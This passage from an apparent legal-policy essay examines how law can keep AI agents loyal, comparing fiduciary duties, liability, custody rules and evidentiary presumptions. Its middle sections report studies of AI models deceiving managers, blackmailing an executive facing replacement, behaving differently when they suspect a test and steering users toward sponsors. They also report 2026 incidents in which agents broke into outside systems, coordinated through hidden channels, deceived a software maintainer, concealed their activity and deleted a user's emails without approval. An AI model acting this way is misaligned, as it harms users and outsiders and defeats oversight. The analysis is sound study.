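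Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence rather than any motive. An agent that misreads a cancellation policy needs better training or a simpler task, not a loyalty rule. The user who lost $600 cannot easily tell whether incompetence or disloyalty caused her loss.

### Will liability make providers build loyal agents?

A sanction may not have to influence an AI agent if it influences the company that trains it. Kolt credits the legal scholar Lawrence Solum with comparing AI agents to corporations, which can't be imprisoned either. Fines still change what corporations do because people run them. The company that provides an agent decides how to train it, which accounts it can use and how much it can spend, and can also stop offering it.

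Some American legislators are relying on liability to make developers build safer AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* (2026) describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they fail to install reasonable safeguards when they know, or have reason to know, that an agent can hack. Hawley says companies would then have "every incentive to keep their products safe". The bill concerns hacking, but the same reasoning applies to disloyal purchases.

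In the booking example, suppose the preference for non-refundable rooms costs users $600,000 a year in total, and the provider could remove it for $400,000. If the provider had to compensate every user, it would pay for the repair. If the probability of effective enforcement is only 0.3, it expects to pay $180,000 and leaves the agent as it is. Courts could restore the incentive by raising the total award to $2 million, which is the loss divided by that probability. This liability is for users' losses, whereas disgorgement would give the provider no reason to act because it made no extra profit.

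In ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that a company could avoid liability under such a rule by failing to control its AI programs. Kolt would instead consider who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. He also draws on the rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent.

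Liability for carelessness, however, normally covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A provider that tested its agent sensibly and missed an odd preference would owe the user nothing. Strict liability would make the provider pay for the user's loss even without fault, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs at work. The user would still have to prove that the agent caused her loss.

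Even complete liability can only make a provider want a loyal agent. The provider may not know how to build one or how to tell whether it has succeeded. A careful provider could then limit what the agent can spend or require the user's approval for large bookings, and those precautions would help regardless of the agent's aims.

The provider pays only for disloyalty that is discovered, so a system whose disloyalty is never discovered costs it no more than a loyal one. If engineers retrain the agent after every complaint, they will remove the steering that users notice. They may leave the rest, or even teach the agent to steer where nobody complains, a risk that researchers have begun to study in experiments. Liability therefore works best for faults that a provider can find more easily than its users can.

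### Training an agent to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that, at least where the stakes are high, developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal instructions. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, as it long ago did on corporations.

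Earlier writers imagined programmers translating statutes into code, which is practical for only a few precise rules. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. A developer could therefore train an agent to apply the law as written, including its vaguer parts.

Training offers an answer to Lemley and Casey. An agent that obeys a rule because of its training doesn't need to fear a penalty, so it doesn't matter that it has no money to lose. A strict loyalty rule would also be comparatively easy to teach. The booking agent could check whether a hotel pays the agent's provider and, if so, ask the user before booking.

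But the agent can apply this rule only if it knows about the commission, and the provider may prefer not to tell it. A provider that profits from steering also has little reason to train an agent to refuse to steer, unless someone makes it. So in commercial conflicts, whether the agent follows the law depends on some sanction against the provider.

An aim acquired in training raises a different difficulty. The training that is supposed to instil obedience to law also produced the unwanted preference. It may instil both, leaving an agent that knows the law thoroughly and obeys it except where its other aims matter more. The saboteur that behaved perfectly under review would pass a test of law-following as easily as a test of loyalty.

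An agent could also obey the wording of every rule and still serve its user badly. A booking agent breaks no law when it chooses a non-refundable room at the normal price. Kolt accepts that simple rules against illegal conduct can help, but he thinks agents will need subtler guidance for interpreting incomplete instructions. He suggests both a general duty of loyalty and training that leaves the agent uncertain about what its principal wants, so that it is more likely to ask. In the booking example, asking about refunds would have saved the user $600.

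### Giving an AI system something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that if penalties fail because an AI system has nothing to lose, the law could give it something to lose. They would let some advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, as companies can.

Their concern is much larger than hotel bookings. They consider AI systems with human-level abilities whose goals conflict with ours, and they argue that each side would have reason to disable the other first. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace, 5 if it attacks alone, nothing if only the other side attacks, and 1 if both attack. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Now suppose that property and enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and that trade adds 4 to what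 each gets from peace. Keeping the peace is worth 7, against 5 for attacking, as long as the other side keeps the peace too. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows their argument.)

An AI agent's assets would also matter for the deterrence condition. If W is everything a wrongdoer can be made to pay, W is zero for an AI agent today. If the agent had $10,000 in an account and the probability of effective enforcement were 0.3, the threat of losing the whole account would create an expected loss of $3,000, which would outweigh any smaller gain from wrongdoing.

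Fining an AI agent's own account works only if the agent has some use for money. A system with ambitious long-term goals might, because money helps with most goals. The booking agent that favors non-refundable rooms probably wouldn't. Fines are also harder to apply because a provider may run thousands of copies of one model. If each copy has its own account, fines no longer deter a copy that has emptied its account. If they share one, a fine for one copy's conduct falls on all of them.

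Kolt's more basic objection is that an agent that cares about its own finances has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else. He quotes Oliver's remark that programming AI systems this way would artificially create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". At present, a hotel that wants to bribe the booking agent has to bribe the agent's provider. If the agent had an account and a reason to fill it, the hotel could pay the agent directly. A court could again seize the agent's profit under the no-profit rule, but only because the law had made secret profits possible. Kolt has a similar worry about agents that value their freedom. The threat of shutdown might deter them, but it would also give them a reason to resist being shut down.

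The objection is decisive against giving money to an ordinary shopping or booking agent. It is weaker in the case Salib and Goldstein describe, where the system already has its own aims and the conflict exists whether or not it owns anything. In that case, the prospect of future trade might give the system a reason not to attack. But refraining from attack falls far short of single-minded loyalty, and the system might still cheat a particular client if it expected nobody to find out.

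Assets could also serve the narrower purpose of compensating victims, which Oliver discusses too. But the agent doesn't need to own them, because insurance or a bond in the provider's name would pay the user her $600 just as well. If the agent owned nothing, a hotel would still have no way to bribe it with money.

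## Have AI agents' hidden actions been detected, and how quickly?

Someone has to discover an AI agent's disloyalty before anyone can be made to pay for it. Researchers can measure concealment in experiments because they design the situation and can see everything the agent does. Real incidents in 2026 also showed how long companies and their victims took to notice what AI agents had done without permission.

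### Agents that hide their reasons

One early experiment produced behavior close to a breach of fiduciary duty. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio at a firm that badly needed better results. Another trader tipped it off about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that its manager disapproved of trading on such tips, but it bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs. Its reports to the manager on those trades nearly always gave another reason, such as market trends, and it usually kept to that story when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

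The researchers knew the real reason for the trade because GPT-4 had written out its reasoning in private notes. The simulated manager saw only the trade and the report. Enforcing a strict rule against trading after a tip would not have required the notes, because the firm's records could show both the tip and the trade. GPT-4 also made the trade less often when its instructions described a higher risk of getting caught, so the prospect of detection can influence a system that has no money to lose.

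In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 evaluations, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. After the researchers trained the models to reason about written principles against deception, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

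Some of this large improvement may disappear outside a test, because the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, models behaved better if they thought someone was evaluating them.

A larger difference appeared in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues for the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about a run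 might have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use to see whether they could tell them apart. Shown one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. An agent with that level of skill would make mistakes, and in the earlier example of a saboteur that behaves perfectly whenever it expects a review, even occasional mistakes made a long clean record informative. But these were 2025 models, and such a record would be less informative for models that recognize tests better.

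Suspecting a test can also have the opposite effect and make a model more willing to cause harm. In 2026 Anthropic built a simulated version of a cybersecurity exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real companies. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would have done in a real system.

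A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects a grade for good conduct, or do things it would otherwise refuse because it thinks nothing is real. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A court is an outside observer, so the model might be less forthcoming with one.

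### Assistants that favour a sponsor

None of those experiments involved a commission. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) did test commercial conflicts. It gave AI models a company's reasons to promote a sponsored product, then had them advise a customer. Most models sacrificed the customer's interests in several situations. 83% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored alternative 94% of the time, though the customer could see it doing so. Qwen 3 Next hid prices unfavorable to the sponsored product 24% of the time.

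Those percentages depend on how researchers set up the conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four such experiments on twelve models and found three places where a replication could go wrong without any visible error. It also found that users could remove the preference for sponsored products in every model by adding an instruction of about thirty tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to their request. This defence did not apply to harmful sponsored products.

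An investigator could also use this result by sending an assistant the same request many times, with and without the protective instruction, and comparing the recommendations. A large difference would suggest steering even if the assistant denied it. Erik Lie similarly found backdated stock options by looking for a pattern that was not visible in any single grant.

Ordinary users see only one conversation and rarely notice when an assistant steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose an e-book using either a traditional search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an assistant promoted them, compared with 22.4% when a search engine placed them prominently. Most did not detect the promotion. When the researchers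 told the assistant to conceal the promotion, participants' accuracy in detecting it fell below 10%.

Marking the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence. This weakens the case for a rule that lets a provider keep its commission after showing a label, because the assistant can still steer a user who has read it. Informed consent in fiduciary law demands much more than a label. But a label would still help with enforcement, since it records that a commercial relationship existed.

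Providers may have a commercial reason to leave advertisements in answers unlabelled. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps the user's question, the answer and the advertisement constant, and varies where the advertisement appears and whether it is labelled. It notes that an advertisement inside an answer may read more smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one. US endorsement guidelines already require people to disclose connections that might affect an endorsement's weight. Genasci Smith and colleagues say the guidelines should in principle cover agents, but it is unclear how regulators will enforce them when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement.

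These experiments show what models will do when a company asks them to sell, so they are not evidence that any commercial assistant is secretly steering its users today. If one were, the scale of its business would make the steering harder to hide than a single trustee's land sale. The provider described earlier steers 100,000 hotel bookings a year. Even if only 1 user in 100 noticed and only 1 in 100 of those complained, there would be about ten complaints. One complaint to the right regulator could lead it to examine the provider's accounts, which should show the commissions.

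### The incidents of 2026

Real agents took hidden and unauthorised actions in 2026, but the best-documented cases were break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they usually switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions.

The dates in the table come mainly from reports by the organizations that ran the tests: OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up, and the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

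| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | When the public learned | How it came to light | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion by 16 July; OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July | 16 July (the intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face's monitoring, then an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI | Partly: Hugging Face rebuilt systems and replaced credentials, but the agents had copied private data |
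| Three Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's review of 141,006 old test runs | Partly: a malicious package came down after an hour, but one model had copied and deleted records |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic found test records that its first review had missed | Unclear; Anthropic notified those affected |
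| Agents in AISI's tests target people and open-source projects | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI's general security monitoring | Mostly: the worst attempts failed, and AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left |

Concealment does not explain why some cases took longer to discover than others. The agent in AISI's case deceived outsiders the most. It invented online identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI still discovered the activity within three days and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's longest delay was between six and eight months, yet Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in any of its four cases. The company had the records in its own files but had not checked them for such incidents.

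The victims did not always notice either. Hugging Face, an AI company, discovered the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring. But Anthropic reached two of its first three victims before it published, and neither had detected anything. One software package that Claude published ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. Without that disclosure, the three organisations might still not know. It is worrying for enforcement if one company's victims depend on another company's candour to learn that they have a claim.

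### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI's delay looks short in the table because it is counted from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own chronology lists signs from well before the break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and by 26 May some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity test and to the improvised message board, but the response team on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the software store, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They took that copy of the store offline, revoked credentials and restricted how agents could use the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed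 on 7 July, and agents got back on the internet the next day through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or why it mattered. In late May, some agents had also used Hugging Face credentials they found online, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But the agents that set up the July message board came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made another message board a more obvious idea.

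The deterrence condition used a single probability of discovery. OpenAI's chronology suggests there are at least two, the probability that someone sees the act and the probability that someone then understands it. Several people at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening, and the company didn't stop the test until 20 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI had each found something wrong, but they needed each other to connect their discoveries. Hugging Face had described an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI had found an intrusion into its own systems that at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's software store during its investigation. A victim must identify the company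 responsible before it can bring a claim against it, which in this case took both companies' records.

### Plenty of records, little agreement on motive

The surviving records were far more detailed than any trustee's accounts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, dated to the minute. The agents had also written down much of their reasoning as they went along, which gave investigators a kind of evidence that Lord Eldon did not have.

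METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this material with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

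The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used computing credits worth about $400,000. They could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. METR found small alterations by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

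OpenAI also controlled access to the records and could remove non-public information from METR's account. METR took no payment apart from the credits, and it says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It acknowledges considering whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The arrangement is better than a trustee auditing himself, but the company that might have to pay still decided who could see the evidence.

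From these records, the investigators could establish what the agents did, but they had more trouble establishing why. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat on a test by finding the solutions on Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. Both explanations involve cheating, but the motives differ, even though the two organisations had access to many of the same records.

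Anthropic changed its mind about the motive for the break-ins. In July it saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and it attributed the break-ins largely to a mistake in the set-up. The instructions had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude apparently took real companies for part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

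The company had tested those statements by restarting Mythos 5 at different points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness together with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Lord Burrows had the same worry about fiduciaries who deceive themselves into believing they are acting honestly.

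This is good evidence for the first step in the argument about strict loyalty rules, that motive is hard to prove. It was hard to prove here even though the model had written out its reasoning, investigators could rerun events, and the company had no obvious reason to make its model look worse. But nobody disputes that agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so a rule that depended only on unauthorized entry would have been much easier to apply.

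### Rerunning the agent

Restarting an agent from an earlier point in its history also gives a court a kind of evidence it can never have about a person. In *Rukhadze*, Lord Briggs objected to asking what a fiduciary would have done without the breach, partly because the answer depends on hypothetical events. An investigator can create those events for a restarted AI agent and observe what it does.

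An expert could test the hotel-booking agent, whose training made it prefer non-refundable rooms, by giving it 1,000 similar requests from users who had asked for flexibility. If it chose a non-refundable room in 700 of them, although a refundable one cost only a few dollars more, the user would have strong evidence that her booking was not an isolated mistake. That evidence would partly fill the gap that strict rules leave when there is no commission to find.

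Anthropic's results also show that a single run can mislead. An internal research model broke into an outside company's systems, realised they were real, and stopped. Anthropic at first took this as encouraging, but in most reruns of the episode the model kept attacking, so the good behaviour may have been luck. A judge who saw only the original record would have viewed the model too favourably.

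The method requires someone to keep the exact version of the model, as OpenAI did when it put its research model in restricted storage. It also requires that the model not treat the rerun as a test, which is the same problem raised by the experiments on test awareness.

### What the delays mean for enforcement

Most of these delays are trivial for a court because the victim of a breach usually has years to sue. Even an eight-month delay would rarely matter to a beneficiary seeking an account of profits.

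AISI's three days was the shortest of the four delays, but an agent can do a great deal in much less time. According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An agent like these could have finished such an attack several times in three days. Most of the harm at Hugging Face that money or repairs could not put right, chiefly the copying of private data, happened before anyone could have gone to a judge.

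Slow detection can also let later agents use what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, later agents also found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. By contrast, a trustee dismissed for disloyalty does not normally leave his successor the means to repeat the breach.

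The incidents are still imperfect evidence about loyalty. The agents exceeded their authority, mostly at the expense of outsiders, but no commission or secret buyer was involved, and the closest thing to a gain was a better test result. Whether the company that ran the test should pay for the damage is a separate question of liability. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and that its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

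The tests were also unusual. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as one phenomenon, since they arose from different failures and none occurred in ordinary commercial use. AISI, for instance, allowed internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, whereas at Anthropic the access was a mistake. Many of the OpenAI agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which seems to have pushed them towards cheating. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack such systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

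Agents have also surprised ordinary users in smaller ways. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. Missing emails are easy to notice, but it is hard to tell that a hotel bill is $40 a night higher than it needed to be.

No one can work out a detection rate from these cases, because the undetected ones are missing. Anthropic came closest to a systematic count. After finding its fourth case, it searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic's first search had also seemed thorough and had found only three of the four. The check also depended partly on the model being checked, since Claude did much of the searching. AISI's tests have a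 clearer denominator. Its staff found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 with Mythos 5. But those tests combined a hard task with open internet access, so Mythos 5's rate of about one in five is little guide to how an agent that books hotels would behave.

Investigations on this scale also happen only when the harm is large or embarrassing. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, security consultants and two research groups. No one will investigate like this for a user who has lost $120 on a hotel, even if the agent's records would prove her case.

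## Can controls applied in advance do what later enforcement cannot?

Nobody will investigate a $120 overcharge as thoroughly as the break-in at Hugging Face, so an ordinary user would be better off if a control had stopped the bad booking or at least made it easy to prove. Shavell also argues for advance regulation when a harm is too large for the wrongdoer to pay for. Financial law already contains several controls of this kind, and researchers have proposed others for AI agents.

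A strict loyalty rule can fail because an agent hides a conflict, structures a deal to fall outside the rule, or does something a court can't undo. No available control deals with all three.

| Control | Hidden conflicts | Structuring | Irreversible acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Weak, because someone hiding a conflict won't ask | Fair, if the approver looks at the whole deal | Strong, for deals that reach the approver |
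| Separate custody of assets | Strong against theft, weak against a disguised buyer | Weak | Strong for money, weak for information |
| Presumptions against missing records | Fair, once someone notices a gap | None | None |
| Logs, identifiers and incident reports | Fair | Fair, if someone compares many cases | Weak, unless a bank or other third party can refuse a request |
| Outside audits | Fair | Fair | Useful mainly before an agent's release |

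### Permission before the deal

The US Investment Company Act of 1940 governs mutual funds and similar pools of investors' money. Congress passed it after an SEC study found that people who ran funds had used the funds to get rid of their own bad investments. Section 17(a) bars people who run or promote a fund, and their affiliates, from knowingly selling their own property to the fund or buying property from it. It also bars them, with narrow exceptions, from borrowing from the fund. If the trustee in the land sale ran a fund that owned the land, his company could not buy it, even for the full £1.2 million.

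He could ask the SEC for an exemption. The SEC must grant one if the evidence shows that the terms are fair and reasonable, that nobody is overreaching, and that the deal fits the fund's stated policy and the purposes of the Act. Langbein would let a trustee defend a conflicted sale in court by proving its merits. Section 17 allows a similar defence, but before the sale, while the fund still owns the land. If the SEC refuses, nobody has to trace a profit or recover the land from a housebuilder.

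This review happens only if the trustee applies for it, and a trustee who has hidden his ownership of the buying company won't apply. Section 17(a) doesn't physically prevent the sale, so someone would still have to discover his ownership afterwards.

A family could close part of this gap by requiring a co-trustee to approve every sale of land, whether or not anyone has declared a conflict, so that the trustee could not avoid review by keeping quiet. The co-trustee might not find out who owned the buyer, but she could ask before the land was sold, and she could refuse simply because £1.0 million looked too low. However, every honest sale would take longer.

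The Act also has some defences against deals structured to avoid it. It covers affiliates of affiliates, so an insider can't avoid it just by putting one company between himself and the fund. But affiliation depends partly on a fixed threshold, which is owning 5% of a company's voting shares. Someone with 4.9% falls below it, although he may still be an affiliate if he controls the company in some other way. Adams and Brown, the two trustees who bought land cheaply from each other's trusts, would be harder to catch. If each ran a fund, friendship alone would not make either man an affiliate of the other's fund, so neither sale would need permission under section 17(a).

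Under Section 17(e), an affiliate who acts as the fund's agent in buying or selling property may not accept payment for it from anyone, apart from a regular salary from the fund or ordinary earnings as a broker or underwriter. The Act also limits brokers' commissions. A similar rule for booking agents would forbid the $72 that the expensive hotel paid the agent's provider, even if the provider had told the user about it.

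### Keeping the assets out of reach

Section 17(f) requires a fund that manages a portfolio to keep its securities with a qualified bank, with a stock exchange member that follows SEC rules, or in its own custody on terms the SEC sets. The SEC can also require independent accountants to inspect the fund's assets.

If a bank holds a fund's securities, the fund's cash must generally stay in a bank's custody too. The fund may keep an ordinary checking account, but the balance must not exceed the amount of its fidelity bond, which insures against theft by the people who can draw on the account. The bond therefore covers the most they could steal from it.

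Controls applied in advance deal directly with the problem of a wrongdoer who cannot pay. An employee with $50,000 of his own could never repay the loss of a $300 million fund, but that matters much less if he can reach only $500,000 without the bank's help and an insurer covers that amount.

Separate custody also creates records that the fiduciary doesn't write. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud collapsed in 2008, managed clients' money outside the 1940 Act's system. His own firm claimed to hold the clients' shares and printed statements listing trades that never happened. The SEC's inspector general later found that SEC staff had looked into Madoff several times without checking his trades with an independent third party. If a separate bank had been responsible for holding the shares, its records would have listed none.

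A custodian is less useful against a disguised buyer. In the land sale, a bank holding the trust's property would see the deeds go out and £1.0 million come in, as in any other sale. It would not know that the trustee owned the company buying the land unless it had a duty to find out.

For an AI agent, custody has an advantage over a legal duty to ask permission, because it works even if the agent disobeys. Suppose a user with $20,000 in the bank gives her booking agent a card with a $500 limit, and the agent's provider posts a $500 bond. The agent might still choose a hotel that costs $120 too much, but it can't use the card to empty her savings, and the bond would cover her loss even if the provider went bankrupt.

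Information is harder to protect than money. Capping an account balance doesn't protect medical records, and a bond can't undo the disclosure once an agent has shared a user's records with another company. The only reliable protection is to limit what the agent can read. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to restrict agents to the data and access they need for each task. They say agents now routinely get much more.

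### A truck deal in 72 countries

Countries differ in how much they rely on approval before a conflicted deal and on lawsuits after it, so a rough comparison is possible. In *The law and economics of self-dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) asked lawyers around the world how their country's law, as of May 2003, would treat the same hypothetical deal. The final sample covered 72 countries.

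Mr James owns 60% of Buyer, a listed food company, and 90% of Seller, a chain of hardware stores. Seller has closed many of its shops and has trucks it no longer needs. James proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash equal to 10% of its assets. He sits on Buyer's five-member board, he picked two of the other directors, and his son is the chief executive. If Buyer overpays by $100, James's stake in Buyer loses $60 but his stake in Seller gains $90. He ends up $30 richer, and Buyer's other shareholders lose $40.

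The study scored each country from 0 to 1 on two measures:

- Control before the deal. Half of this score depended on whether shareholders with no interest in the deal had to approve it. The other half depended on what James and Buyer had to disclose first, and on whether an independent expert had to review the terms.
- Control after the deal. Half of this score depended on what Buyer had to disclose in its regular reports. The other half depended on how easily shareholders could sue, obtain evidence, hold James and the directors liable, and have the deal cancelled. A country received full marks for cancellation only if a court could cancel a deal for being unfair or involving a conflict of interest.

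The average of the two scores is the anti-self-dealing index, which ranged from 0.08 in Ecuador to 1.00 in Singapore.

Britain relied mainly on control before the deal. An independent adviser had to support the directors' view that the terms were fair, and shareholders had to approve the deal without James voting. Once they had done so, a lawsuit had little chance. The United States did the reverse. In Delaware, the board could approve the purchase with James taking part, but if shareholders sued, the directors had to prove that the process and price were fair. (SB 21 has since made that test easier to avoid.)

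Djankov and colleagues then compared the scores with the state of each country's stock market, allowing for national income and the time courts took to enforce payment of a bounced cheque. The table gives the change associated with a rise of two standard deviations in each score, a large difference between countries. The control premium is the extra price buyers pay for a block of shares large enough to control a company. Economists use it to estimate how much controllers expect to take for themselves.

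| Outcome | Average | Stronger control before the deal | Stronger control after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market value as a share of GDP | 59% | 32 points higher | 34 points higher |
| Control premium | 11% | 9 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Listed companies per million people | – | No clear link | 67% higher |
| Share of large companies that their top three owners hold | 47% | No clear link | 9 points lower |

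Control before the deal did about as well as control after it on the first two outcomes, but only control after the deal had a clear link with the other two. The length of prison sentences and the availability of fines had almost no link with any of the four outcomes.

These correlations are weak evidence about cause and effect. A large stock market may instead create investors who demand better laws. The study tried to address this by using each country's legal tradition, which is much older than its stock market, but it acknowledges that legal tradition also shapes other laws that affect investors. It scored the law as written, not how courts applied it. Switzerland's rules strongly favoured insiders, yet its stock market was among the most valuable relative to its economy. The study also tested the two scores separately, and common-law countries tended to do well on both, so the figures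 can't show which kind of control has more effect.

A more important limit is that, in the questionnaire, James had made every disclosure and obtained every approval the law required. The results therefore concern disclosed conflicts and don't show whether prior approval works against someone who hides his interest in the seller.

Under French law at the time, shareholders had to approve deals like James's unless the terms were "normal". He could avoid the vote by calling his terms normal, which is a simple form of structuring. But in practice companies almost always held the vote, because a court could later cancel an unapproved deal that harmed the company. An agent that expected to hide the conflict, or that didn't care about lawsuits, would not have this reason to seek approval.

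### When the records are missing

Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who fail to produce evidence that they should. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith did not produce the stones at trial. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced them, it should assume they were the finest that would fit the setting.

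Trust law applies the same idea to accounts. A trustee has to explain what happened to everything he received, and if he hasn't kept proper records, the court resolves doubts against him. He gets credit only for payments he can show were proper, and the beneficiary doesn't have to prove that the trustee stole the rest.

The same presumption could apply to an AI agent's provider in three situations, with very different results.

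In the simplest case, a user gives her agent $1,000 for a trip, the log shows $800 of bookings, and nobody can account for the other $200. Under the trust rule, the provider would owe her the $200 unless it could show that the agent had spent the money properly. She would not need to know whether the agent had made a mistake or sent the money to a partner company.

In the second case, the user knows about the action but the provider has no record of how the agent chose it. Her card statement shows a hotel at $240 a night, and she wants to know whether the agent saw a suitable one at $200. A court could presume that it did and award her the $120 difference for three nights. Without this presumption, a provider that steers users has good reason to keep poor records. Suppose a user would win 80% of the time with a complete log but only 10% without one. The provider would then gain a lot by deleting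 the log. If the presumption raised her chance without a log to 90%, the provider would do better to keep it.

In the third, the agent sends her travel plans to a marketing company and leaves no record. No money is missing, and she has no reason to suspect anything. The presumption can't help, because nobody knows there is a gap to explain.

A presumption about missing records also doesn't address structuring, since Adams and Brown could keep perfect accounts. And if the provider has no money, the user may win her case but recover nothing.

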